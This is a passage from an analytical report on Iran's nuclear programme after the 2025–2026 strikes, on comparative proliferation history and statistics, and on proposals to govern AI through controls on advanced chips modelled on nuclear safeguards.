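| US intelligence | After June 2025, unchanged in May 2026 | A bomb | About nine months to a year |
| Institute for Science and International Security | May 2026 | A working weapon | Unlikely even in one to two years |
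| James Acton, Carnegie Endowment | August 2026 | A bomb | Less than a year, perhaps much less |
| Arms Control Association | August 2026 | Weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, if Iran can reach its stock and has some advanced centrifuges | Weeks |

The last row is only a breakout time, so it does not contradict the others. The real dispute is between the intelligence agencies and the institute, partly because the agencies estimated how long a bomb would take, while the institute asked how likely the attempt was to work at all.

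But the two also disagree about whether the damage of 2026 matters, and the institute has a reasonable point. In early 2025, with three plants running and so much 60% uranium, Iran could have enriched enough for a first bomb within weeks. Most of the three to six months in the old American estimate must therefore have been time to build the weapon. Destroying the sites where Iran would do this work should make it take longer.

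The American estimate may have stayed the same because enrichment and weapon work can overlap. Since June 2025, Iran would first have to dig out its uranium and set up new centrifuges. Its remaining weapon specialists could work during those months, so damage to their sites would delay the bomb only if it held them up for longer than the enrichment did. Nobody has published a breakdown of the estimate, so whether the analysts reasoned this way is unclear. Reuters gives simpler explanations. American strikes in 2026 mostly targeted conventional forces, and few nuclear targets remained that aircraft could easily destroy. Eric Brewer, who once led American intelligence assessments of the programme, said the unchanged figure did not surprise him because, as far as anyone knew, Iran still had all its nuclear material.

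Neither side's evidence is very good. Satellite images show a ruined building, but they cannot show whether Iran had moved the equipment out beforehand. The Institute for Science and International Security also has a policy to defend, since its *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli Strikes* proposed after the June 2025 strikes that prompt Israeli attacks could follow if Iran broke a future agreement. Reuters relied on anonymous sources and reported that some assessments within the government fell outside the consensus, but its sources were contradicting the White House, which had reason to prefer a longer delay.

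The two findings can be roughly reconciled. The 2026 strikes may have done more to raise the risk that a first Iranian bomb would fail than to lengthen the minimum time Iran might need to build one. That risk could matter a great deal to a government deciding whether to try, but it is less reassuring to Iran's enemies, who have to plan for the possibility that the attempt succeeds.

### Whether knowledge can be bombed away

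Opponents of military action often say that bombs cannot destroy knowledge. In August 2026 Ellie Geranmayeh of the European Council on Foreign Relations said of Iran's nuclear programme that "the capability is largely still there". Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, argued that force alone could not permanently remove that capability. On the day the second campaign began, Gerami (2026) wrote about the limits of force in *Twice Bombed, Still Nuclear*.

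"I think everyone agrees knowledge can't be bombed," Albright told Reuters, "but know-how certainly can be destroyed." He thinks the killings made it much less certain that Iran could build a bomb that worked as intended. He is applying MacKenzie and Spinardi's distinction between written and tacit knowledge to the killings. If Iran needs as long to train new specialists as the American weapons laboratories did, the loss of expertise will last far longer than the damage to buildings.

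How much Iran lost depends on whether those killed had trained successors, and no outsider has established whether they had. Part of the uncertainty is over whether Iran stopped its organised weapons work in 2003. If it did, the people with direct experience were a small and ageing group by 2025, and killing 14 of them may have removed much of that experience. If SPND continued the work, as Israel contends, younger staff would have learned from older ones, and the killings would have done less damage. A continuing programme would therefore have given Israel a better reason to attack, but it would also make the attack less likely to have had a lasting effect.

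In June 2025 the institute wrote that the scientists' deaths had disrupted Iran's ability to build nuclear weapons "in the short term". Jim Lamson, a researcher who has studied the killings, told WHMI that their full effect on weapons work was unclear, and that the strikes on the sites where the scientists had worked would create further obstacles in the near term.

A first bomb may also not need such rare expertise. A crude device demands less skill than an advanced arsenal, and the three Livermore physicists designed a bomb without any weapons experience. But they never had to build it, and experience helps most with building. Dennis calls tacit knowledge a "show slower", and losing it seems likely to slow a programme rather than stop it.

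In Iraq after 1991, inspectors destroyed the plants and took control of the fissile material but left the specialists alone. The CIA still estimated that Iraq was at least five years from having enough material for one bomb. In Iran, Israel and the United States have killed leading scientists and wrecked the plants but have not seized the uranium, and American intelligence puts Iran about a year or less away. Some of the difference is because Iran's enrichment staff were always far ahead of Iraq's. Even so, the two estimates make it hard to conclude that people matter more than material. According to the Reuters report, the unchanged American estimate likewise suggests that a serious further delay may require destroying or removing the uranium. American officials had considered sending troops into Isfahan to get it.

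Bombing can also change what a government wants. The 1981 attack on Iraq's reactor seems to have led Iraq to put more money and staff into its weapons effort. The same might happen in Iran, whose leaders have seen that stopping just short of a bomb did not protect them. Some American officials expect the opposite. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, argues that Iran is less of a threat because it could no longer defend its nuclear sites against air attack if it rushed to build a weapon. Albright also rejects the idea that Iran came out of the war stronger (Iran International, *Top nuclear expert rejects claim Iran emerged stronger from war*, 2026). Nobody has published evidence that Iran has decided to build a bomb. As of August 2026, satellite images showed no resumed enrichment and no attempt to retrieve the buried uranium.

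### Losing track of the uranium

Inspectors measure a country's stock of uranium once, put seals on the containers and cameras in the rooms, and then record what comes in and goes out, so they do not have to weigh the whole stock at every visit. As long as that record has no gaps, they can say what the country has on any given day. The IAEA calls this "continuity of knowledge". Once the record breaks, old measurements show only what the country used to have, and inspectors have to find and measure everything again.

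The IAEA stopped its work in Iran for safety reasons when the bombing began on 13 June 2025, and IAEA (2025) notes that Iran agreed to this. The agency had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, and estimated the remaining 8 kg from the plants' operating records. In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo in September on how inspections could resume. UN sanctions came back into force later that month. On 20 November the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding regular reports on the stock, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over the same day.

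By late February 2026, inspectors had returned at least once to all but one of the sites that the bombs had missed, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). They had to stop again when the second war began. Between the end of February and early June, they reached only Bushehr. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026) described the result as a "near-total, ongoing loss of monitoring".

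The IAEA cannot give the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium. It aims to check highly enriched uranium every month, but by December 2026 it had not seen the Iranian stock for almost a year and a half. Even if inspectors returned, they might never account for all of it, because bombs may have burst some containers and buried others. One significant quantity is about 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, less than a tenth of the stock, so inspectors could recover nine tenths and still be missing more than that amount. They would then have to judge whether the missing uranium was lost in the rubble or taken away. This is harder to judge because the containers are small enough to move without heavy equipment.

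Stolen or hidden uranium would be most useful to Iran if it also had a secret place to enrich it, which is why the IAEA is interested in the enrichment plant that Iran declared the day before the first attack. On 13 November 2026 the agency told its members that it did not know the plant's "exact location, status for safeguards purposes or whether it contains nuclear material". Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) adds that diplomats believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels, where much of the 60% uranium was, but a senior diplomat said nobody knew for certain. Iran says the plant was attacked but has not said whether it held any uranium.

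The IAEA knows so little about the plant partly because in 2021 Iran stopped following a rule that requires a state to hand over design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. Iran went back to an older rule, which normally lets a state wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrives. The IAEA says Iran had no right to make that change on its own.

The November report also mentions regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels. The Arms Control Association infers in *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) that the IAEA fears Iran may be moving some of the uranium towards the new plant. But the IAEA described the same traffic in nearly the same words in February, so the November report may be repeating an old observation. In any case, vehicles at a tunnel entrance are weak evidence of what is happening inside.

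Iran blames the attackers for all this. Its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, said in November that holding Iran responsible would reverse cause and effect, according to the Iranian state media report *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (Press TV, 2026). Iran has told the agency that normal inspections are not feasible while the threats continue. Grossi replied that Iran could not make its obligations conditional on an end to the threats. He has also said repeatedly that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities.

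Iran's complaint has some merit. Two countries bombed these sites even though Iran had let inspectors into them, and collapsed tunnels are unsafe to enter. But Iran could provide much of what the IAEA wants without a visit, including a report on what happened to its uranium. In February the agency offered to look at the Isfahan plant's design papers at an office in Tehran, and nine months later it still had not seen them.

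### The stalled talks

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Davenport and Rostampour (2026), in *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, think the council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China can veto anything it proposes. A similar report in 2006 led to sanctions. The inspection system can still establish that a state has broken the rules, but it depends on the large powers to respond.

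The remaining option is a deal between Iran and the United States. They reached a ceasefire on 8 April and signed a memorandum on ending the war on 18 June. The memorandum gave them until 17 August to agree on the nuclear programme and the lifting of sanctions, but they did not reach an agreement in time. American intelligence analysts had concluded in July that further strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's position, and described the two countries as stuck between peace and war, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026).

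Little had changed by early December. Vice President JD Vance wrote to the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council proposing direct talks. Araghchi called the letter positive but saw "no need to meet with the Americans at this stage". On 12 November Trump said that the United States did not need a deal and told Vance to work on crime and corruption in American cities instead. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported on 7 December that the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though far fewer than in the spring. The United States was blockading Iranian ports, and Iran was still claiming attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf.

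Araghchi told a Qatari television channel that Iran had never left the negotiating table and was waiting for a sign of American sincerity, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026). He said the United States could earn some trust by meeting Iran's seven demands, or by taking smaller steps that would let the two sides discuss them. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, had said in September that Iran would submit to verification as part of an agreement. The IAEA insists that Iran must give it access with or without an agreement, but in practice its inspectors are also waiting for talks.

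## What separated the states that built weapons from those that did not

Pakistan built a bomb from flawed drawings. Libya bought better drawings but did not build a bomb, and Iran stopped just short of building one. The countries are so few and differ in so many ways that it is easy to find examples to support almost any explanation. A fair comparison also has to include the countries that tried and failed, gave up early or never tried.

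### Forecasts of a nuclear crowd

In *The President's News Conference*, Kennedy (1963) said he was "haunted by the feeling" that the four nuclear powers of the time might become 10 by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He thought a president in the 1970s might face 25. There were six in 1970, counting Israel, and seven in 1975, counting India, which had exploded a device the year before. There are nine today.

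Kennedy made his prediction while defending the slow negotiations on a nuclear test ban, and said it would come true "unless we are successful". He therefore had a reason to make the consequences of failure sound bad. But intelligence analysts later made a similar mistake. After India's nuclear explosion, the CIA predicted that 10 other countries had the potential and the incentive to build weapons, according to the history website Bunk. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have built them since.

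Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, calls the old fear that power reactors would spread nuclear weapons at least partly a "self-defeating prophecy", because governments that shared it introduced inspections and export rules that helped prevent proliferation. Kennedy's forecast may have failed for the same reason, or he may have overestimated how many governments wanted the bomb.

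### Why the lists of programmes differ

*When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 17 that launched one and 10 that acquired weapons. The second figure is unsettled, since a summary of the paper on another institute's website gives 16.

Scholars agree fairly well on which states acquired nuclear weapons, but much less on which ones tried to. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, divide the path to a weapon into three stages. In Way's updated list, which Miller uses, a country "explored" weapons if it seriously considered building them, and "pursued" them if it took an important step, such as making a cabinet-level decision or developing technology with no other use. Jo and Gartzke (2006), in *Codebook and Data Notes for “Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation”*, instead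 date a programme from when the country's leader authorised it or, if it was secret, from the year nuclear activity noticeably increased.

Under Jo and Gartzke's rules, 21 countries had weapons programmes. The 21 include Sweden, Romania and Yugoslavia, which Way classes as having only explored the option. They exclude Australia, Egypt and Libya, which Way classes as having pursued weapons. Sweden is hard to classify on any such list because it did research for years without deciding whether to build weapons.

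The dates are just as uncertain. Jo and Gartzke say Pakistan had a weapon in 1987, other scholars say 1990, and Pakistan did not test one until 1998. In the codebook, the heading for Yugoslavia gives 1948 as the start of its programme, but the text below gives 1953. The codebook also lists 2002 as the end of Iraq's programme, although inspectors had destroyed most of the plants by 1993.

### South Africa and North Korea

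South Africa and North Korea built weapons with much smaller industries than the early nuclear powers had.

Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, reports that five heads of South African laboratories trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and that at least one of them, J. W. de Villiers, later ran South Africa's Atomic Energy Board. Most of this training was in peaceful technology. Carrigan finds that almost every country with a successful programme similarly sent some of its own scientists abroad early on, brought them home, and hardly ever recruited foreigners for important work.

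South Africa's government allowed research on nuclear explosives in 1971, and in 1974 Prime Minister John Vorster ordered the Atomic Energy Board to develop the ability to make them. The country enriched its own uranium, had its first weapon in 1979 and eventually built six. President F. W. de Klerk ordered officials to dismantle them in February 1990, and South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991.

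The people who had made South Africa's weapons still knew how to build them after the weapons were dismantled, and the country kept its civilian nuclear industry. But the government no longer wanted a bomb, and treaty membership put its nuclear material under safeguards. If MacKenzie and Spinardi are right about tacit knowledge, South Africa's ability to build weapons has probably weakened as its designers retired.

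North Korea took much longer. Jo and Gartzke date its programme from 1982, when South Korean intelligence first reported construction at Yongbyon, where North Korea later made plutonium. In a 1994 agreement with the United States, it promised to give up the programme, but it went on to work on enriched uranium as well, with help from Khan.

By the 1990s American intelligence analysts thought North Korea already had one or two weapons. Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, explains that they had estimated its plutonium stock and assumed that making a weapon from it would be easy. But the first test, in 2006, largely failed, and Hymans says the second, in 2009, did not work properly either. North Korea tested four more devices by 2017, the last of them far more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb. If the plutonium estimates were right, it had enough material for a bomb about a decade before it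 could show that it had a weapon.

### The cases side by side

The table covers the ten countries that built weapons and five that did not. The years run from the start of the weapons programme to the first test or first assembled weapon. They mostly follow Jo and Gartzke's starting dates and the test dates in Wellerstein's *Proliferation, Nuclear*. Britain's count starts in 1947, when it began its own project after the wartime partnership with the United States.

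| State | Design knowledge | Source of material | Industrial skill | Political will | Outside pressure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Own | Own uranium and plutonium plants | Very strong | Wartime priority | None | Built, 3 years |
| Soviet Union | Stolen | Own plutonium | Uneven, but concentrated on the bomb | Top priority from 1945 | Rivals bought up ore | Built, 6 years |
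| Britain | Remembered from Los Alamos | Own plutonium | Strong, short of staff | Firm | United States ended cooperation | Built, 5 years |
| France | Own | Own plutonium | Strong | Lukewarm at the top | No treaty yet | Built, 6 years |
| China | Mostly own | Own enrichment, some Soviet parts | Weak overall | Firm | Soviet help ended in 1960 | Built, 8 years |
| Israel | French help | Plutonium from French-built plants | Small, French-trained | Firm | United States objected too late | Built, about 11 years |
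| India | Own | Plutonium, using a Canadian-supplied reactor | Moderate | On and off | Outside the treaty | Exploded a device, 10 years |
| South Africa | Own | Own enrichment | Modest | Firm until 1989 | Outside the treaty | Built, 8 years; later dismantled |
| Pakistan | Reportedly Chinese | Own enrichment, stolen centrifuge design | Weak, but with trained staff | Firm | Export controls, cancelled French plant | Built, about 15 years |
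| North Korea | Unclear | Own plutonium, later uranium | Modest | Firm | Sanctions and a 1994 agreement | Tested after 24 years |
| Sweden | Largely own | No reprocessing plant | Strong | Never decided | American opposition and cheap fuel | Stopped in the 1960s |
| Japan since 1945 | None known | Large plutonium stock | Strong | None | Treaty and American alliance | No programme |
| Iraq | Unfinished | A few grams | Moderate, badly managed | Real, but not first priority | Refused supplies, air raid, war | Failed after 10 years |
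| Libya | Bought, unused | None | Very weak | Doubtful | Embargo, seized shipment | Gave up after more than 20 years |
| Iran | Partial, from past research | Uranium at 60% | Good at enrichment | No known decision to build | Sanctions, sabotage, bombing | No weapon |

Libya lacked the people and industry to use what it bought. Iraq had more of both, but because of mismanagement and refused sales, it had almost no material when the war came. No Japanese government has wanted the weapon. Sweden never decided to build one, so it never built a reprocessing plant. Iran also seems not to have decided to build one, though it came much closer to a bomb than Sweden did. The strikes of 2025 then destroyed its plants.

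These 15 cases are not a random sample, so the other countries on Jo and Gartzke's list are a useful check. Defeat ended the German and Japanese programmes in 1945. South Korea signed an agreement for a French reprocessing plant in 1972, then ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 after the United States guaranteed to protect it. Taiwan dismantled its reprocessing facilities in 1976 under foreign pressure. Romania's programme ended when the Ceaușescu regime fell in 1989, and Argentina and Brazil, which had been watching each other, gave up their programmes together in 1990. Yugoslavia stopped twice, in the early 1960s and in 1987. Egypt, which Jo and Gartzke exclude, never got the large reactor it needed to make plutonium.

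None of these histories cites the lack of a weapon design as the reason a country stopped. This is only limited evidence that design was not an obstacle, because a country that gives up before it has any material never finds out whether its design would have worked.

### Hymans on why programmes slowed down

Hymans found that later nuclear weapons programmes took longer than earlier ones, even though nuclear technology had spread since 1945. By his count, seven countries launched dedicated weapons projects before 1970, and all seven succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten countries that had launched one since then, three had succeeded, after about 17 years on average, six had failed, and Iran's result was still open.

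Hymans mainly blames management. A weapons programme needs many specialists to cooperate, think for themselves and report problems honestly. In countries with weak civil services, politicians interfere in technical decisions and try to get results with threats and rewards, so the staff learn to avoid drawing attention to themselves. In 1987, for example, Hussein Kamel asked Mahdi Obeidi how long his group would need to get Iraq's first centrifuge running. Obeidi thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so, and answered one. Kamel gave him 45 days, and in the rush an expensive rotor cracked on its first test.

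Neither wealth nor dictatorship as such explains the pattern. China built a bomb soon after a famine, while Iraq and Libya had oil money and failed. Hymans cites Holloway's finding that Soviet physicists kept considerable professional independence even in Stalin's police state. According to a Carnegie Endowment review, the book on which Hymans's article is based draws similar conclusions from Yugoslavia and Argentina.

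The slowdown appears on both lists, but its size differs. On Jo and Gartzke's list, seven of the 12 countries that began programmes before 1970 succeeded (58%), compared with three of the nine that began later (33%), counting North Korea. On Hymans's list, the success rate falls from 100% to 30%. Most of the difference between the lists comes from wartime Germany and Japan, Sweden, Yugoslavia and Taiwan, which Hymans's stricter definition leaves out.

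The dividing line is also a problem for his theory, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. Hymans replies that the treaty became a serious obstacle only in the 1990s, when export controls tightened and inspectors began acting "less like tourists and more like detectives". He is right about dual-use goods and hidden sites, but outside pressure had already stopped Taiwan's reprocessing work and France's sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan in the 1970s. Denying states technology may therefore explain more of the slowdown than he allows.

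Hymans admits that the quality of a state's institutions is hard to measure, and someone who already knows that a programme failed will easily find bad management in it. Pakistan's programme was badly run in several ways but still succeeded.

In 2012 Hymans wrote that Iran might need a very long time to build a bomb or might never manage it. He pointed out that American and Israeli officials had mostly predicted an Iranian bomb by 2000, then by 2005, 2010 and 2015. Iran still has no known weapon, so his forecast has been more accurate than theirs. But Iran's engineers went from enriching uranium to 20% to producing a large stock at 60%, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its managers crippled the programme. Iran may have no weapon because it has not decided to build one, which is at least as good an explanation.

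### Does foreign help spread the bomb?

*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) estimated how "sensitive" nuclear assistance changed the chance that a country without nuclear weapons would acquire them in a given year, holding other measured factors constant. The study covered 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. It defined sensitive assistance as help making a weapon, a substantial amount of weapons-grade material, or help building an enrichment or reprocessing plant.

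Countries that had received such help were about eight times as likely to acquire weapons as similar countries that had not. Among the 18 countries that already had weapons programmes, those that had received help were more than four times as likely to succeed. Industry mattered even more. A country that made its own steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity was about 31 times as likely to acquire weapons as one below that level.

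These ratios are based on very few events. Nine countries acquired weapons in the period, and only three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, had received sensitive help. Of the 12 recipients Kroenig lists, only North Korea has built a weapon since then. But Kroenig found that the result held when he removed China, Israel and Pakistan one at a time.

Kroenig concludes that a country's ability to build weapons explains more than its desire for them, and calls the support for the role of desire "modest". His figures are less clear-cut. His main model implies that a country in a long-running military rivalry was about 11 times as likely to acquire weapons, a bigger effect than foreign help had. It also implies that a defence pact with a nuclear-armed ally cut the chance by about 83%. Both estimates are much less certain than the one for foreign help, but that does not mean the effects are small.

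Kroenig's earlier research found that suppliers tend to help countries with which they share an enemy, and a country with a dangerous enemy has more reason to want a bomb. To account for this, he compared recipients with countries that had similar incomes, rivalries and other recorded traits, and the estimated effect of assistance grew. But he could not match countries on how determined their governments were to build a bomb, because no dataset records it.

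Kroenig's result seems to conflict with Montgomery's argument that Khan's sales slowed his customers down. Part of the reason may be that Kroenig records assistance only as present or absent, so Libya counts the same as Israel and Pakistan. Libya got crates of parts and some training. France built Israel a reactor and a reprocessing plant and trained its scientists, and Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until an enrichment plant was running.

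### Civilian nuclear power

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, argued that even peaceful nuclear help spreads nuclear weapons. Using more than 2,000 bilateral civilian agreements from 1950 to 2000, he found that recipients were more likely to start weapons programmes and to finish them, especially if they also faced security threats. He counts help that seems harmless, such as training scientists. Carrigan's account of South Africa fits this finding well.

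Miller studied power reactors instead of agreements and found no such link. He lists 28 countries that had power reactors built or under construction and never pursued weapons. Argentina is the only country that had a working power reactor before it began pursuing weapons, and historians doubt that it ever meant to build a bomb. Miller accepts that a power programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that it also attracts attention from foreign intelligence agencies and makes sanctions more painful, since most countries with reactors depend on imported fuel and equipment.

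The two studies measure different things, because more than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a reactor. Training and research contacts could therefore help a weapons programme even if a nuclear power industry restrains one.

Miller's raw figures for 1954 to 2000 also show how much depends on definitions.

| Definition of a nuclear power programme | Yearly chance of starting to pursue weapons, without one | Yearly chance, with one |
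|---|---|---|
| Reactor operating | 0.25% | 0.17% |
| Reactor operating or under construction | 0.20% | 0.51% |

Countries with power programmes look slightly less likely than others to start weapons programmes on the narrower definition, but more than twice as likely on the broader one. Multiplying the percentages by the number of yearly observations gives only about 15 starts in total. One was in a country with a working reactor, and four were in countries with a reactor working or under construction, so reclassifying three countries reverses the result. Miller found no significant link after controlling for wealth, industry and security, but 15 events are too few for any method to give much certainty.

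### What the statistics cannot settle

Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, complained that researchers seldom check whether their findings hold for different start and end dates. CSIS warns that adding or removing a few cases can also change a study's conclusions. Bell (2016), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, tested the variables that other scholars had proposed and found that few explained past cases well, and even fewer improved predictions. Kaplow argues that the causes of proliferation have changed over time, which would make a single average for the whole period misleading.

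More data would not remove every difficulty. A dataset would show Sweden as a treaty member without weapons, but Sweden had dropped its plans two years before it signed, so the treaty can hardly have caused that decision. Other governments may never have started a weapons program because they expected suppliers to refuse or inspectors to catch them. Those would be the treaty's greatest successes, but in a dataset they would look the same as countries that were never interested in weapons.

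Research on outside pressure has the same problem. Using data from 1945 to 2012, Petrovics (2021) argues in *The Right Tool* that lasting offers of cooperation are the best way to get a country to give up its programme, and that coercion sometimes works but often backfires. South Korea's acceptance of American protection fits the argument for cooperation. But governments may save coercion for the most stubborn cases, which would make it look less effective than it is.

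### Material, designs and delay

A nuclear weapon cannot work without fissile material, and no country has found an easy way to get it. All ten countries that built weapons had plants to make their own, though Pakistan reportedly also received some uranium from China. No country is known to have built a bomb entirely from material it bought or stole. But having the material does not mean that a country will build a weapon, or that it can build one quickly. Japan has tonnes of plutonium and no weapons programme, and North Korea apparently needed years to turn its plutonium into a working weapon.

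Getting a design from others predicts little about whether a country built weapons. In the table, four of the five countries that got one built weapons (the Soviet Union, Britain, Israel and Pakistan), and Libya did not. Six of the other ten also built them. The difference between 80% and 60% is weak evidence because the group is small and hand-picked, and Israel got French plants along with the design.

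Denial usually delays a weapons programme, as it probably did in the Soviet Union and Iraq, though nobody can say exactly by how long. Taiwan and South Korea gave up altogether, but both depended on American protection, which gave the United States leverage over them that it lacked over Stalin. Delay matters most if a government's reasons for wanting the bomb fade before it finishes. Argentina and Brazil had each spent more than a decade on their programmes when they agreed to stop. Pakistan's rivalry with India continued, and Pakistan kept working until it had a weapon.

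## Whether AI chips can be controlled like fissile material

Some AI researchers and executives hope that governments can control AI through advanced chips, much as they control nuclear weapons through fissile material. Training an AI model takes enormous computing power, known as "compute", usually from thousands of specialised chips in a data centre. Training produces model weights, a file of numbers that anyone who has it can copy. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, named the IAEA as a precedent in testimony to the US Senate, as the historian Röhrlich recounts in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*.

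### Ore, centrifuges and chips

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) drew the comparison in detail in an appendix to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*.

| Stage | Nuclear | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Making the input | Mines and mills turn ore into uranium concentrate | Factories turn raw materials into chips |
| Processing | A plant enriches the uranium | A data centre trains a model on the chips |
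| Less dangerous result | Low-enriched uranium | A model below some level of capability |
| More dangerous result | Highly enriched uranium | A model above that level |

Producing fissile material and making AI chips are both slow, difficult and expensive, which gives outsiders a chance to monitor the work. Both products also have a quality that can be measured, such as the percentage of uranium-235 or the number of operations a chip performs per watt. Chips are physical objects that a government can count and withhold, unlike the data and algorithms an AI developer also needs, which are information and spread easily.

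The comparison between chips and fissile material is inexact, as Sastry and colleagues admit in a footnote. An enrichment plant changes the uranium that passes through it, whereas chips stay in place and process data. A chip is therefore more like a centrifuge than like uranium, and a data centre is like an enrichment plant. If so, the relevant nuclear precedent is the control of centrifuge parts, which did not stop Pakistan. The IAEA's stricter accounting of highly enriched uranium would correspond to accounting for trained models, which are files and can be copied.

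In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, propose "to treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Sellers would apply for a licence that identified the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, with help from cameras that reveal tampering, and would verify the disposal of old chips.

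The main purpose of the proposed chip controls is to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states. For rivals such as China, the proposal relies more on deterrence, in which each power threatens to sabotage any project that might give another a decisive lead. Its evidence for focusing on chips is a correlation of over 95% between the compute used to train models and their scores on standard tests. This supports the view that more compute makes better models, but the amount of compute that a dangerous capability requires falls as training methods improve.

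### An agency and a treaty for AI

Haydn Belfield (2024), one of Sastry's co-authors, proposes AI counterparts to the nuclear institutions in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. An International AI Agency would set safety standards, check that countries followed them and promote access to the technology. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would correspond to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that complied with the agency's standards, much as the treaty's members export nuclear equipment only where IAEA safeguards will apply.

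The agreement would begin with a register of advanced chips, which Belfield thinks could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Random audits would follow, and then security features built into the chips. Members would withhold chips from states outside the agency only in the last phase. The rules would cover about one in 400,000 of the world's chips.

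Belfield also points out that advanced chips are hard to stockpile, because new generations soon make them uncompetitive. In this respect, chips may be easier to control than uranium. A country can keep highly enriched uranium for as long as it likes, but it has to keep buying chips to stay at the front of AI, so suppliers would keep their leverage after the first sale. This leverage is much weaker over a buyer who does not need the best model, because old chips still work.

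Belfield answers three common objections to an IAEA for AI. Critics say governments do not agree on the danger, and he replies that systematic testing of models will supply evidence. Critics also object that AI is intangible software, and he answers that training it requires costly equipment and a great deal of energy. His answer applies to training but not to the finished model file. Some critics call the IAEA a failure, but he says most assessments find it remarkably successful. Its record in Iraq and Iran is more mixed.

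China is a harder problem. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, because the United States and China distrust each other and China objects to American chip controls. The Soviet Union, by contrast, belonged to both the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. An agency without China could still keep advanced chips away from smaller states, but it could not inspect one of the two countries whose AI programmes matter most.

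*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes a "pause button" that could stop anyone from training a model with more than a set amount of compute. It would rely on limits built into chips, a global register, checks on customers and production quotas. The paper cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty as one inspiration, but the treaty sets no quota on how much uranium its members may enrich. The plan would need far more agreement among governments than the treaty did.

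### How concentrated the supply is

Sastry and colleagues cite a count of between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers, while some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues against the comparison but describes the same bottlenecks. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the manufacture of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Nvidia dominates chip design.

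The count is slightly unfair because it compares the narrowest points of one supply chain with a whole list of goods from another, but the difference is large enough to matter. Agents for Pakistan and Iraq could often find another supplier when one firm refused to sell to them, while a chipmaker that ASML turns away has no comparable alternative.

How long control over AI chips will last is uncertain. AI Frontiers calls the dominance of a few firms temporary and expects that Chinese companies could eventually catch up. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports assessments of China's chip industry that range from "generations behind" in important areas to near parity with recent Western designs. The Combined Development Trust's control of uranium ore did not last, but an advanced chip factory is much harder to build than a mine, so control over chips should last longer.

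### What inspectors could see

A large data centre uses far more electricity than a centrifuge plant and is probably easier to find. Belfield expects that by 2030 a data centre for training the largest models could need 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. Hendrycks and colleagues say satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres.

Inspectors can find a data centre without knowing what its owner is using it for. As Ansari notes, power use alone is not enough to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and nobody has published a false-alarm rate for this method. Software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy when the operator cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who is trying to disguise the work. A completed computation also leaves no physical trace like the dust from an enrichment plant,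 which may reveal work that finished long ago.

Developers may also spread training over several sites. Start-ups have already used computers on different continents to train models with up to 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. These models are small by the standards of the leading companies, and Ansari reports that it is still unclear whether the method can keep up with those companies. If it can, a large, visible data centre will no longer be a reliable sign of advanced training.

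AI chips are harder to find than nuclear material. They emit no radiation for a detector at a port to pick up, and they sit in the servers of banks, universities and internet companies. They are also numerous. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of one family of AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, according to the research group Epoch AI. That is about 30 times the number of seals the IAEA checked in all of 2025.

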